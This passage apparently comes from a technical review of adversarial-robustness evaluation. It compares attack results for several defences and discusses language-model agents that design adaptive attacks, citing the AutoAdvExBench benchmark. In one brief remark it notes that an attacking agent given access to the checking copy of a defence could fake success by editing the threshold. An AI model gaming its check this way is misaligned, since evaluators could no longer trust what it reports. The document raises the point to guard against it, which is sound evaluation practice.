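PGD with 100 steps gives a worse AUGRC than AutoAttack, even though it produces fewer wrong labels. With the Cutout augmentation, the AUGRC of ordinary adversarial training was 12.2 under AutoAttack and 15.5 under PGD, while that of IKL-AT rose from 12.1 to 14.1. In the averages that Sournac and colleagues report, IKL-AT's accuracy was roughly 60% under PGD, about four points higher than under AutoAttack. By the formula for the AUGRC, its ROC area must then have fallen from 0.90 under AutoAttack to about 0.75 under PGD.

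EV-AT's lead also shrank under PGD. With Cutout, its AUGRC under AutoAttack was 10.4, compared with 11.2 for the next best method. When every method used entropy as its score and faced PGD, the figures were 13.1 and 13.4. In the same PGD test with AugMix, they were 13.2 and 13.3, a gap well within the variation between random seeds. The switch to entropy may explain part of the change, since EV-AT's clean results were also slightly worse with it.

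So the benchmark is good evidence about accuracy under attack, but it can't show which of the seven methods would best resist an attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted. An adaptive test would not be hard to build. EV-AT's probabilities are the softmax of log α, so an evaluator could run the multi-target search on them unchanged. The rejector checks entropy, and pushing one wrong class's probability towards 1 also pushes the entropy towards zero.

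### Attacks written by language models

Many evaluations lack an adaptive attack, partly because designing one takes an expert's time. In their 2020 review, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped test whether language models could design these attacks.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a language model has to break defences against adversarial examples on its own. Some of the defences are real, and others resemble homework exercises. Their agent, a language model that works through the task in steps, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%), so performance on the exercises was a poor guide to performance on real code.

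These figures date from March 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so a current agent would probably break more of the real defences.

An evaluator can already use such an agent as one more attack in the fourth step. A success is easy to verify by running the altered image through an untouched copy of the defence and checking the size of the change, the label and the decision to accept. The agent must not have access to this copy, because it could then "succeed" by editing the threshold.

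An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence than a success. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a defence is weak, and the agent breaks 21% of weak defences. If the agent fails, that chance drops only to 76%. If the agent could break 90% of weak defences, a failure would lower the chance to about 29%.
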